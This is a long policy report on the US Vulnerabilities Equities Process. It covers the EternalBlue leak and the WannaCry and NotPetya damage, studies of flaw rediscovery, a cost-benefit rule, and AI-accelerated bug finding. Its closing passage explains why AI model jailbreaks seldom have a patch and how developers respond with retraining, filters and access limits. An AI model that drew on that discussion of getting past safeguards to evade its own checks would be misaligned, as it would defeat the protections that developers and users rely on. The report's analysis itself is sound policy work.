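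When the 2010 rules became public, civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part and that nobody seemed to represent the public. An outside member would need a security clearance, and someone from a software company would learn about flaws in competitors' products. Officials could also reply that the Commerce Department already represents industry. Instead of giving outsiders a vote, Schwartz and Knake proposed having the agencies' inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch, audit whether agencies followed the rules. These audits would resemble the British Commissioner's inspections and avoid most of the problems with an outside vote.

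Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can measure the risks it is supposed to weigh. She says that even Microsoft struggles to do this for its own products. The company may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but resellers and other manufacturers build the same code into medical devices, banking machines and power systems without telling it. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* adds that officials often don't know whether an attacker has already found a flaw.

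Even if the board needs only a rough comparison, uncertainty about hidden copies does not consistently favour either side. Hidden copies mean that more users are at risk than the board estimates, which favours disclosure. But these copies are also the least likely to receive a patch, so disclosure could leave their users worse off. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on what each member assumes where evidence is lacking.

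Wyden's office considers the oversight too weak even with the classified reports. An aide told Zero Day that the public does not know how many decisions are unanimous, how many involve "offensive agencies outvoting defensive agencies", or how many are settled on appeal. Yearly totals would carry little risk of revealing to a target how the NSA got in, though officials can fairly object that details of a single case might. Schwartz and Knake, who had worked with such secrets, saw no danger in publishing how many flaws the government finds, discloses and retains, and how long on average it keeps a flaw before disclosing it. They submitted their paper to the NSC for review before publishing it.

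The government has since adopted some of their proposals:

| Proposal in 2016 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| An executive order binding all agencies | The 2017 charter applies to all agencies but is a policy |
| Public criteria for decisions | Published in the charter |
| A clearly defined process | Mostly public, though some exemptions are classified |
| Periodic review of retained flaws | Annual, with no limit on how long a flaw may stay secret |
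| No purchases under non-disclosure agreements | The charter still allows for such agreements |
| Secretariat at Homeland Security | Still at the NSA under the charter |
| Yearly public totals, including flaws retained | The law requires totals for disclosure and patching only |
| Wider oversight by Congress | Yearly classified reports to the intelligence committees |
| Audits by independent bodies | Neither the charter nor the reporting law requires them |

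### The case for keeping some flaws

The process's defenders mostly argue that some retained flaws produce intelligence that nothing else can, and few defend secrecy for its own sake. Schwartz and Knake describe an investigation in which police receive all their information about a suspect through an undisclosed flaw. If the police report the flaw, the patch ends the investigation. The charter argues more broadly that exploiting a flaw is sometimes the only way to discover a much larger intrusion into other people's systems. It also states that the government did not create these flaws, and that attackers would still find others if the government disclosed every flaw it holds.

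Police hacking provides another argument against disclosing every flaw. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple's help to open a dead terrorist's iPhone, and many technical experts said they would rather investigators broke into individual phones than have the government require a back door in all of them. Breaking in sometimes requires a zero-day. If the government required no back doors and also disclosed every flaw it found, the police would have fewer ways into a locked phone.

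Schwartz and Knake go further and claim that giving up zero-days completely "would amount to ending signals intelligence". This seems exaggerated, since agencies can also tap cables, serve legal demands on American companies, and exploit known flaws on unpatched machines. It is plausible that they would lose some important targets, but outsiders cannot check this because the agencies' successes are classified.

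Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, takes the opposite view, arguing that a government that learns of a flaw should always disclose it and decide only how and when. In practice, this differs less from the police example than it seems, since the police could report the flaw once the investigation ended. Obama's review group had also recommended using zero-days only rarely and briefly, for important intelligence. The charter permits much more than that, since the board can renew a decision to retain a flaw year after year.

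The cost of replacing flaws may explain some of these renewals. According to Schwartz and Knake, an agency that gives up a flaw it is using will usually need another. They proposed that agencies start looking for a replacement as soon as the board decides to retain a flaw, so that the government could disclose the old one sooner. Congress would have to pay for agencies to find many more flaws than they need. Each flaw would stay secret for less time, but the total number of secret flaws would fall only if agencies disclosed the extra ones.

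### Policy in 2026

Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who used to work for the federal cybersecurity agency, told Zero Day early in President Trump's second term that the White House could adjust the 90% figure to favour defence or offence. He could "easily imagine" the default becoming retention unless there was a reason to disclose. This was a prediction, and the government has not publicly announced such a change, but the public would have no way of noticing one without figures after 2023.

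Since then, the administration has expanded both disclosure and hacking. It has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes flaws found by AI to the people who can repair them (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the large number of such flaws requires changes to the VEP itself. On 12 August 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that allows private American companies to break into the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The White House published it as *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) describes the memorandum as part of a more aggressive American posture and notes that key details are missing.

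The permitted operations include secretly entering a computer to collect information, and disrupting or destroying systems. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure people, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. Companies must pass vetting, and the departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

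Some of this work will probably require zero-days, but the published text does not mention the VEP. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research, also found nothing in the text about disclosing vulnerabilities. The closest passage is an instruction to create a framework, in line with a classified annex, that "accounts for other United States Government equities". "Equities" could mean the agencies' stakes in a flaw, or only their stakes in a target that another agency is already watching.

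Suppose one of these companies knows of a flaw in the home router from the earlier example and proposes to use it against a fraud ring abroad. The charter covers government contractors, so there is a good argument that the flaw should go to the board. But the company may have found it years before signing a contract, and may want to keep selling it to other customers. If the company gave officials the details only under a non-disclosure agreement, the flaw could fall under the same exemption as one that an agency buys. If it told them only which computers it meant to enter, the government might never learn of the flaw and so would have nothing to submit. The two directors have until about 11 October 2026 to establish operating procedures, which could require companies to report the flaws they use.

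## EternalBlue, a retained flaw that was stolen and used worldwide

Most flaws that a government retains leave no public record. EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing, is an exception because thieves took it from the NSA and a group of leakers published it. Within eleven weeks, hackers had used it in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

### Five years of secret use

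Most public knowledge of the NSA's use of EternalBlue comes from former employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post in May 2017. According to the Post's report, which the Daily Herald ran as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, the agency used the exploit for more than five years, so it must have started by spring 2012.

The flaw let an attacker take control of a vulnerable computer over the network without a password, and without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link. That computer could then attack others on the network in the same way, so a program built around the exploit could spread through a whole organisation by itself, a use the NSA never intended.

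One former employee called the intelligence that EternalBlue produced "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". It also crashed target computers so often that staff nicknamed it "EternalBlueScreen", after the blue error screen in Windows. In the early days, a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. One former employee said that if a target noticed the exploit and turned it on the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable".

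Such fears fit poorly with a NOBUS judgement. The agency's advantage came from knowing about the flaw and from the skill that went into the exploit, and it could lose both advantages at once if somebody copied the files.

### The theft, the patch and the leak

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published samples of hacking tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. It claimed to have taken them from the Equation Group, security companies' name for a hacking team that outside experts identify as the NSA's. Former officials told the Post that the tools were identical to ones that an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, had taken. Prosecutors charged Martin with stealing government property, but it was not clear how the Shadow Brokers had obtained their copies. The Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* reports that the group also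 correctly identified a security consultant, Jake Williams, as a former member of the NSA's hacking unit, a fact he had never disclosed publicly.

A former senior official told the Post that the exploits' intelligence value was "degraded" after the theft, so the Obama administration decided that the NSA should alert the affected companies. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, seven months after the first samples appeared. Microsoft must have spent some of that time writing and testing the patch, but the date of the NSA's warning is not public. The thieves may have had the exploit for part of those months before Microsoft knew about the flaw.

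The Shadow Brokers published a bundle of tools that included EternalBlue on 14 April, according to a memo from CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team. Turning knowledge of a flaw into a working exploit takes time and skill, but the group had published a finished exploit that even a novice could use.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry began to spread on Friday 12 May 2017, four weeks after the leak. It was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Its makers, whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean, had combined EternalBlue with code that spread the program from machine to machine. Britain's National Audit Office, in *Investigation* (2017), reported that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while SC Magazine reported more than 300,000. The victims included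 Russia's Interior Ministry and tax offices in Brazil.

The best account of the harm comes from English hospitals. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and related services. It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 weren't infected but, for example, shut down their email as a precaution or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and at least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled.

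Health officials counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,500, using the usual ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones. The National Audit Office heard of no harm to patients and no ransom payments. But the attack lasted only a few hours at full strength, because a researcher activated a "kill switch" that evening, a mechanism in the program that stopped it from locking more devices.

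American systems mostly escaped harm. The US military and many other institutions had updated especially vulnerable software during the years the NSA used the exploit. Most of the harm occurred in other countries, including at an ally's hospitals. No question in the 2017 charter's list specifically covers such harm.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also used leaked NSA tools, as Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) notes, but its purpose was to destroy data. The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage occurred in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military and called the attack "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been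 infected too. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

The White House statement refers only to "billions of dollars in damage." CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of up to $10 billion. Losses at individual companies are better documented. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* collected most of the figures below. The Merck figure is the company's initial estimate, as reported by SupplyChainBrain.

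| Company | Business | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Drugs | $870 million |
| FedEx | Parcel delivery | $300 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $200 million to $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | About $150 million |
| Nuance | Medical transcription | $68 million |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. In its 2018 results, Merck attributed $410 million of lost sales over two years to the attack, less than half of its initial damage estimate. Dollar figures also leave out some of the harm. Merck could not make enough of its vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer, so it borrowed 1.8 million doses, the entire U.S. emergency supply. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* describes a Pennsylvania hospital group that went about a week without its computer systems for surgery, radiology and heart patients.

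Companies that NotPetya never infected lost money too. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that disruption spread from infected firms to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

Some of NotPetya's damage would have happened without EternalBlue, the NSA's exploit, though it is hard to say how much. NotPetya also spread by using passwords it collected from infected machines, which let it enter computers that had Microsoft's patch.

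### Why the patch did not stop the attacks

WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, and NotPetya 105 days after. Most of the infected devices in English hospitals ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the hospitals could have installed the patch in March. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to do so. It could not force them to act, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had complied. Before the attack, NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 trusts on a voluntary basis, and none had passed.

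About 5% of the health service's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer released patches, though it issued one immediately after the attack. Some copies of XP were inside medical equipment such as MRI scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves, and the companies that managed the equipment often gave poor support. Hospitals could have isolated these machines from the rest of their networks, though they would then have had to do some tasks by hand. Better management of their internet firewalls would have protected hospitals even without the patch. Patching still took time after news of the attack broke, and by the evening of Sunday 14 May only 44% of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches.

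Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the NSA was right to inform Microsoft, but that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. An official who did so in March might have had to explain how the government knew, and so admit that the NSA had used the flaw and lost control of the exploit. A public warning could also have led more attackers to study the patch, although that concern became irrelevant a month later, when the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

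### A Chinese group with related tools

In May 2019, evidence emerged that someone else had been using NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. *Buckeye*, a report by the security company Symantec, describes an espionage group that had been active since at least 2009. Symantec does not attribute the group to a country, but SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* notes that researchers have linked it to China's Ministry of State Security.

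On 31 March 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later a Belgian educational institution. It planted a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA-linked program that gives hackers continuing access to a computer they have broken into. Buckeye got in with a custom exploit that combined two Windows flaws, both zero-days at the time. Two other leaked NSA-linked exploits, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, relied on one of these flaws. The leaked tools did not use the other flaw, which Symantec discovered and Microsoft patched only in March 2019. Symantec did not find that Buckeye had EternalBlue itself.

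How Buckeye got the tools is unknown. Its version of DoublePulsar worked on newer releases of Windows than the leaked one and had an extra layer of disguise, which the original developers may have added. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's software for managing its tools, so it probably had access to only a few of them. Symantec suggests that Buckeye may have built its own version from captured network traffic, perhaps while watching an Equation Group attack. Based on the technical evidence, Symantec considers theft from a badly secured server or a leak by an insider less likely. It was more confident in its press release, reproduced in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, where it called this the first case it had seen of hackers recovering unknown exploits used against them.

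If that explanation is right, using a flaw can be enough to reveal it, because every operation sends the exploit to a computer whose owner has good reason to study it. Securing the NSA's files would not have prevented this, and it could have happened even if the NSA had correctly judged that no rival could find the flaw unaided. The consequences outlasted the NSA's own operations, since hackers kept using the exploit tool and the DoublePulsar variant until at least September 2018. Their targets in 2017 included organisations in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam.

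### Stockpiling and unilateral disarmament

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused governments of "stockpiling" vulnerabilities that they could not keep safe. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), he compared the loss of EternalBlue to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military. He wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to manufacturers rather than hoard, sell or exploit them.

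Unlike a stolen missile, a stolen exploit can be reused and copied without limit, which makes it more dangerous, but a software update can protect machines against it. Microsoft also had some responsibility, because it had written the faulty code and stopped supporting XP. Smith accepted that technology companies have the first responsibility for such attacks, but he put much of the blame for the unpatched machines on customers.

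Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". His reply addresses Smith's proposal for a general duty to disclose, but not the narrower complaint that this flaw was too dangerous to keep for five years. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, pointed out that a flaw in widely used software can give access to more targets but also do more harm if it leaks. Both were very much true of EternalBlue, so the case for keeping it depended on how much intelligence it produced. The public evidence for that is a few enthusiastic remarks by former employees.

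No official has publicly confirmed that the VEP reviewed the flaw before the theft. The NSA was using it by 2012, when the process had lapsed. Broader interagency reviews began in the spring of 2014, but no public record shows whether the NSA submitted a flaw it had been exploiting for two years. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) concluded that the agency turned to the process only once it could no longer prevent the exploit's release. The Post's account fits that conclusion, since it describes discussions inside the NSA before the theft and within the administration after it. But a review would have been classified, so the Post's not mentioning one is weak evidence that none took place.

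### Retention, slow patching and theft

The Conversation argued that if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, users would have had years longer to update, and far more of them would have been safe by 2017. Microsoft still supported Windows XP in 2012, so the old machines that had no patch when WannaCry arrived could have received one. With early disclosure, the NSA would have lost a valuable source of intelligence, and the patch could have helped other attackers. But those attackers would have had to write their own exploit, and the number of vulnerable computers would have shrunk every year.

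Faster patching in the spring of 2017 could have prevented most of WannaCry's damage, even after five years of secrecy. It would have done less against NotPetya, which also spread through stolen passwords, and nothing for the organisations that Buckeye attacked in 2016, before any patch existed. Hospitals that ignored two alerts share the blame for what happened to them. But an agency deciding whether to keep a Windows flaw secret could have predicted that many computers would remain vulnerable for months after any emergency fix.

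The theft was a failure of the NSA's security. Keith Alexander, a former director of the agency, said that it had "absolutely got to do a better job protecting" its tools. The CIA had the same problem. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a large collection of documents about the CIA's hacking tools, and a jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of leaking them. Both agencies lost many exploits within a few years, despite having strong reasons to guard them.

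The government was also lucky that the thieves announced the theft. When the Shadow Brokers advertised the stolen files in August 2016, they gave the NSA a reason to warn Microsoft and left time for a patch. A foreign intelligence service with the same files would have had good reason to stay silent and use them. Critics asked in 2017 what would have happened if the group had published the files in 2014, before the military had updated its computers, or if Microsoft had had no patch ready.

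## How long a software flaw stays secret, and what keeping it costs

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years before it was stolen. Whether an agency can normally expect to keep a flaw secret that long depends largely on rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw. Two American studies estimated the yearly rate of rediscovery in 2017. One put it at about 6% and the other at 11% to 22% for most of the software it covered, a difference large enough to change some decisions about whether to keep a flaw secret.

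### Two attempts to measure rediscovery

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private group of researchers that the report keeps anonymous. Some of the group had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so the collection probably resembles part of an intelligence agency's stock. Another 20 to 30 exploits were too sensitive to share.

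Three analysts checked the group's files for the date it found each flaw. They spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching databases, mailing lists and the web to see whether anyone else had made it public. They had complete dates for 127 exploits, which lasted an average of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Neither the type of flaw nor the product it affected reliably predicted how long it would last, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

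The rediscovery rate depended on how often the holder removed published flaws from its stock. If it removed them yearly, outsiders had published about 5.7% of the stock in the median year. If it removed them every 90 days, the median was below 1%. When all 14 years were treated as one period, the figure was 40%.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, uses manufacturers' records of reported bugs to measure the share of flaws that more than one person reported independently. The records may mark the later report as a duplicate or credit both finders. Almost all the flaws counted were of high or critical severity.

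| Software | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures from October 2017. The first version, published that July, wrongly counted duplicates that Google's automated testing system generated and repeat reports from the same person. It also estimated that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and colleagues removed that estimate from the revision because no public research shows what kinds of flaws the government holds.

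The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

### Why the results differ

The private group kept flaws that skilled researchers had judged worth turning into exploits. People find many of the bugs they report with automated tools, and two people who run the same tool on the same program will often find the same bug. Serious flaws also seem to be harder to find. Herr and colleagues cite figures from Bugcrowd, which runs bug-reporting programmes, showing that 16.9% of the most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next category down.

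The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a rediscovery only if it became public, while Herr and colleagues counted one if a second person reported the flaw to the manufacturer. That second report usually had to come before the patch, since few people report a flaw that already has one. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This may be because several people find the easy flaws at about the same time while the rest stay hidden for a long time, or because the patches ended the count. The records don't show which explanation is right, so it is risky to treat the Harvard figures as a rate that continues year after year.

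Neither study measured how often a rival intelligence service finds a flaw and keeps it secret, the figure that would matter most to the VEP's review board. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised this objection to the RAND figures. Ablon and Bogart had used public discoveries as a proxy for discoveries by an adversary, and they called the assumption behind this weak. Both studies' rates could be too low, because a finder who stays silent leaves no record. The rates could also overstate the danger, because most of the finders counted reported the flaw and did no harm with it.

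The Shadow Brokers' leak gives a rough estimate of how often others find the flaws the NSA holds. Of five serious flaws in the leak, one had already turned up in use elsewhere and been patched. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues warn against relying on it because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

Some people in the exploit trade thought RAND's lifespans were too long. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said the average lifespan was closer to one year and the maximum was three. The exploits' origins may explain part of the disagreement. Those that RAND's private group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which strengthens the case for reviewing flaws that agencies buy under non-disclosure agreements.

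### The chance of still being alone

Suppose somebody else finds a particular flaw with probability r in any given year, regardless of how long it has stayed secret. The chance that nobody else finds it in one year is 1 − r, so the chance that nobody else finds it in t years is (1 − r)^t. The table applies this formula to RAND's yearly rate, the overall Harvard rate and a rate of 20%, which is slightly below the Android rate.

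| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Still alone after 1 year | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 84% | 66% |
| 12.7% | 87% | 67% | 39% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 21% |

If others find the same flaws at the lowest rate, an agency that has kept a flaw for seven years is probably still the only one that knows of it, but at the highest rate someone else probably knows of it too.

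RAND's own results do not fit the formula well. If the rate were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would imply a yearly chance of about 13%, more than twice the 5.7%. One likely reason is that 5.7% is the median across years, so it does not reflect how bad the worst years were. The average life also comes only from the 127 exploits with complete dates. The rate was probably not constant either, since a quarter of the exploits became public within a year and a half, which would have taken about two years at a constant rate. A flaw that has survived its first few years may therefore be less likely to become public than a new one, which would give the board some reason to renew old decisions. But Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discovered flaws faster after 2008 than before.

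Even at the lowest rate, 5.7% a year, a government with 50 flaws could expect others to discover about three of them each year. If the discoveries were independent, the chance of a year with none would be only 5%.

### A rule for deciding

The charter assigns no weights to the board's questions, but a simple rule can combine the main ones. It uses five estimates:

- r, the yearly chance that somebody hostile rediscovers the flaw
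- l, the yearly chance that somebody steals or leaks it
- H, the harm to the government's own side if either happens
- f, the share of that harm that disclosing the flaw and fixing it now would prevent
- U, the value of a year's use of the flaw

The chance that the secret gets out in a year is roughly r + l. Multiplying this by H gives the expected harm, and multiplying again by f gives the part that disclosure would avoid. The government should disclose the flaw if

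(r + l) × H × f > U.

In the earlier home router example, using invented values, r is 0.06, close to RAND's rate, and l is 0.02. If a hostile service with the flaw would do $200 million of damage, and a patch would prevent 80% of it (f = 0.8), the avoidable harm is 0.08 × 200 × 0.8 = $12.8 million a year. If the flaw produces intelligence worth $10 million a year, the government should disclose it. But owners of home routers seldom install updates. If a patch would prevent only 30% of the same $200 million in damage, the avoidable harm falls to $4.8 million a year and the government should keep the flaw secret. The decision changes when f falls below about 63%.

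The choice of which study to apply to routers can also change the decision. With f at 0.3, the overall Harvard rate of 12.7% gives 8.8, which still favours keeping the flaw, while the Android rate of 21.9% gives 14.3, which favours disclosure.

Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for low rediscovery rates, and both help the case for retention. Flaws may be very hard to find, which makes r small. Or software may contain so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one. In that case f is also small, because an attacker who loses one flaw to a patch can look for another. They also give the opposing argument that any chance of rediscovery may be too much if the consequences would be severe enough.

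U is the hardest value to estimate, because the agencies' successes are secret. When a replacement exists, its cost sets an upper limit on U. RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years. For exactly five weapons, that is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year, so the 10 in the router example is not absurd. Most of the effort may go into finding a suitable flaw, since the group that RAND studied took a median of 22 days to write an exploit once it had a flaw.

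The rule ignores attackers who learn of a flaw from its patch and anyone who found the flaw before the board met. H covers only the government's own side, so it would exclude most of the damage that EternalBlue did abroad. The rule also relies on an average, which hides the size of the worst outcome. An 8% chance of a harm of 200 has the same expected value as a certain loss of 16, but a government may reasonably give up more to avoid the former, especially if one theft could release its whole stock. Finally, the board can disclose a flaw later but cannot take back a disclosure, which is a reason to wait when the estimates are poor, provided that nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime.

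### How AI changes the estimates

Both studies describe a period when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, can do much of that work with little human help. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month.

Mosk found that, relative to Chinese and Russian companies without access to the model, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix flaws that people reported to them. Outside researchers, who also had no access, shifted their work to other companies' products. Those who had previously worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

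The share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. The number exploited did not change, so the share fell mainly because the total number of disclosed flaws grew. It is reassuring that publishing the extra flaws did not lead to more attacks, but the result is weaker evidence that defenders deprived attackers of flaws they were already using.

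The model can shorten the useful life of an agency's secret flaw or make the flaw more dangerous to keep, depending on who searches with it first. A manufacturer that finds the flaw will patch it, which ends the intelligence the agency gets from it but also removes the danger. An adversary that finds the flaw can use it, which is the event that r measures.

Microsoft expected its head start to be short. In mid-May 2026 a manager told engineers to treat 31 May as "the day when the rest of the world will have caught up", according to a recording ProPublica viewed. A spokesman later played down the date and said faster exploitation was nothing new. But if that date was even roughly right, historical rates are a poor guide to flaws such a model can find. Raising r to 0.5 in the router example, with f still at 0.3, gives 31.2, three times the value of using the flaw. Google Threat Intelligence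 Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

The same increase in discoveries can lower f. In April alone, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents. The team planned to fix the critical bugs first, turn to the important ones in August and then start on roughly 300 moderate ones. Mythos had found hundreds of critical or important bugs across several popular Microsoft products, and most still had no patch by mid-May. On 14 July, Microsoft released more than 600 patches, three times June's record total. This backlog is consistent with Mosk's finding that repairs were no slower, because he studied disclosed flaws and could not see those that a company had found but not yet published. He also could not see whether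 customers had installed the patches.

A flaw that the government reports may now wait behind hundreds of others, and customers may fall behind on installing so many updates. These delays favour keeping flaws secret, but probably not by enough to offset a large rise in r. If r were 0.5, keeping the router flaw would make sense only if f fell below about 10%. Leaving minor bugs until last is also risky. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official who advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that four low-level flaws combined can be as dangerous as one severe flaw.

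### A review board built for fewer flaws

The VEP is set up to handle a small number of cases. Its review board meets monthly, and the government disclosed only 39 flaws through the process in fiscal 2023. The SharePoint team received nearly six times as many critical and important flaws in a single month. Healey and Daniel want the VEP changed because of this volume. They recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted the makers to know about them.

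An agency could reduce the board's workload by running widely available AI models on the affected software before claiming that a flaw is hard to find. If one of these models finds the flaw in an afternoon, the agency can't maintain that "nobody but us" (NOBUS) could find it, and could disclose it without a meeting. The board could then spend its time on the flaws that the models missed. A rival might still find those flaws, because it may have a better model or search for longer.

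The government has so far added a new body and left the VEP in place. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 of 2 June directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. AI companies, or others using their models, would search software for flaws, the software's makers would write patches, and operators of power grids and similar systems would install them. The White House also wants to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's searches, and says Gold Eagle has begun to receive and rank flaws.

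The announcement does not specify who will participate, how they will choose software to test, whether makers must write patches, or how long findings will stay within the group. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts call the government's promises overblown but expect some help in deciding which patches to install first. That help could be valuable if the backlog is the main problem, since it would raise f for the most dangerous flaws.

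Gold Eagle also exposes a gap in the VEP. Because the charter exempts flaws that the manufacturer already knows about, a bug waiting for a patch at Microsoft does not need to go before the board. That mattered little when few such bugs existed and the government seldom heard of them. Now there are hundreds, and the order includes the NSA's director among the officials who help set up the clearinghouse that collects them. Mayer Brown's summary mentions no rule keeping the findings from the agency's hackers. The government would have a strong reason not to misuse the findings, because companies take part voluntarily and could leave, but the VEP would not require that restraint.

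### Comparing stockpiles without revealing them

Instead of estimating r, governments could check whether they hold the same flaws. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would let them do this without showing one another their lists. Each state would describe its flaws in a standard format, listing the affected product, the type of weakness and the faulty function in the code. The states' computers would then compare these descriptions using multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs. Each state would learn only which of its flaws another participant also holds.

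The reasoning is that a secret flaw is worth less to each state that holds it when other states hold it too. If Washington and Beijing both have the router flaw, neither can claim NOBUS, and each knows that the other could use it to attack routers in its country. Reinhold and colleagues designed the system for states that distrust one another completely. Any participant could check for matches at any time without the others' consent, no neutral authority would run the system, and nobody could alter or withdraw an entry. They rejected a simpler design based on secure computer chips because the states would have to trust the countries that make the chips.

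The descriptions are the weak point, because two states may describe the same flaw differently and miss a match, or describe different flaws the same way and get a false one. A state could also leave its best flaws off the list, so the absence of a match would prove little. If a match did appear, neither state would have to tell the manufacturer, and a state that expected the other to disclose the flaw might rush to use it first. AI could make matches more common, because states that search the same software with similar models will probably find many of the same flaws.

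## Whether AI model weaknesses can be fixed, and who else finds them

The decision rule for software flaws includes estimates of the share of harm that a fix would prevent and the chance that somebody else finds the flaw. Both look very different for AI models. A software patch usually closes a flaw completely, and the main difficulty is getting people to install it. Most AI model weaknesses have no such patch, so a government that reports one may prevent little harm. Some take an expert only minutes to find, so many other people may already have a weakness that a government keeps secret.

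### Why there is seldom a patch

Developers train a chatbot to refuse requests such as how to build a weapon by adjusting billions of parameters until refusals become likely. The same parameters also produce the model's recipes, translations and computer programs. No line of code controls the refusals, so the developer can't fix a jailbreak by editing one. Musser and colleagues trace such weaknesses to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which makes them hard to predict before training ends. Testing every input a user might type is also impractical.

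Developers mostly respond to a weakness in one of three ways. They can retrain the model on examples of the attack paired with the right response. They can add a filter, often a smaller model, that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the main model or harmful answers before they reach the user. Or they can limit access, for instance by banning abusive accounts or offering risky abilities only to vetted customers.

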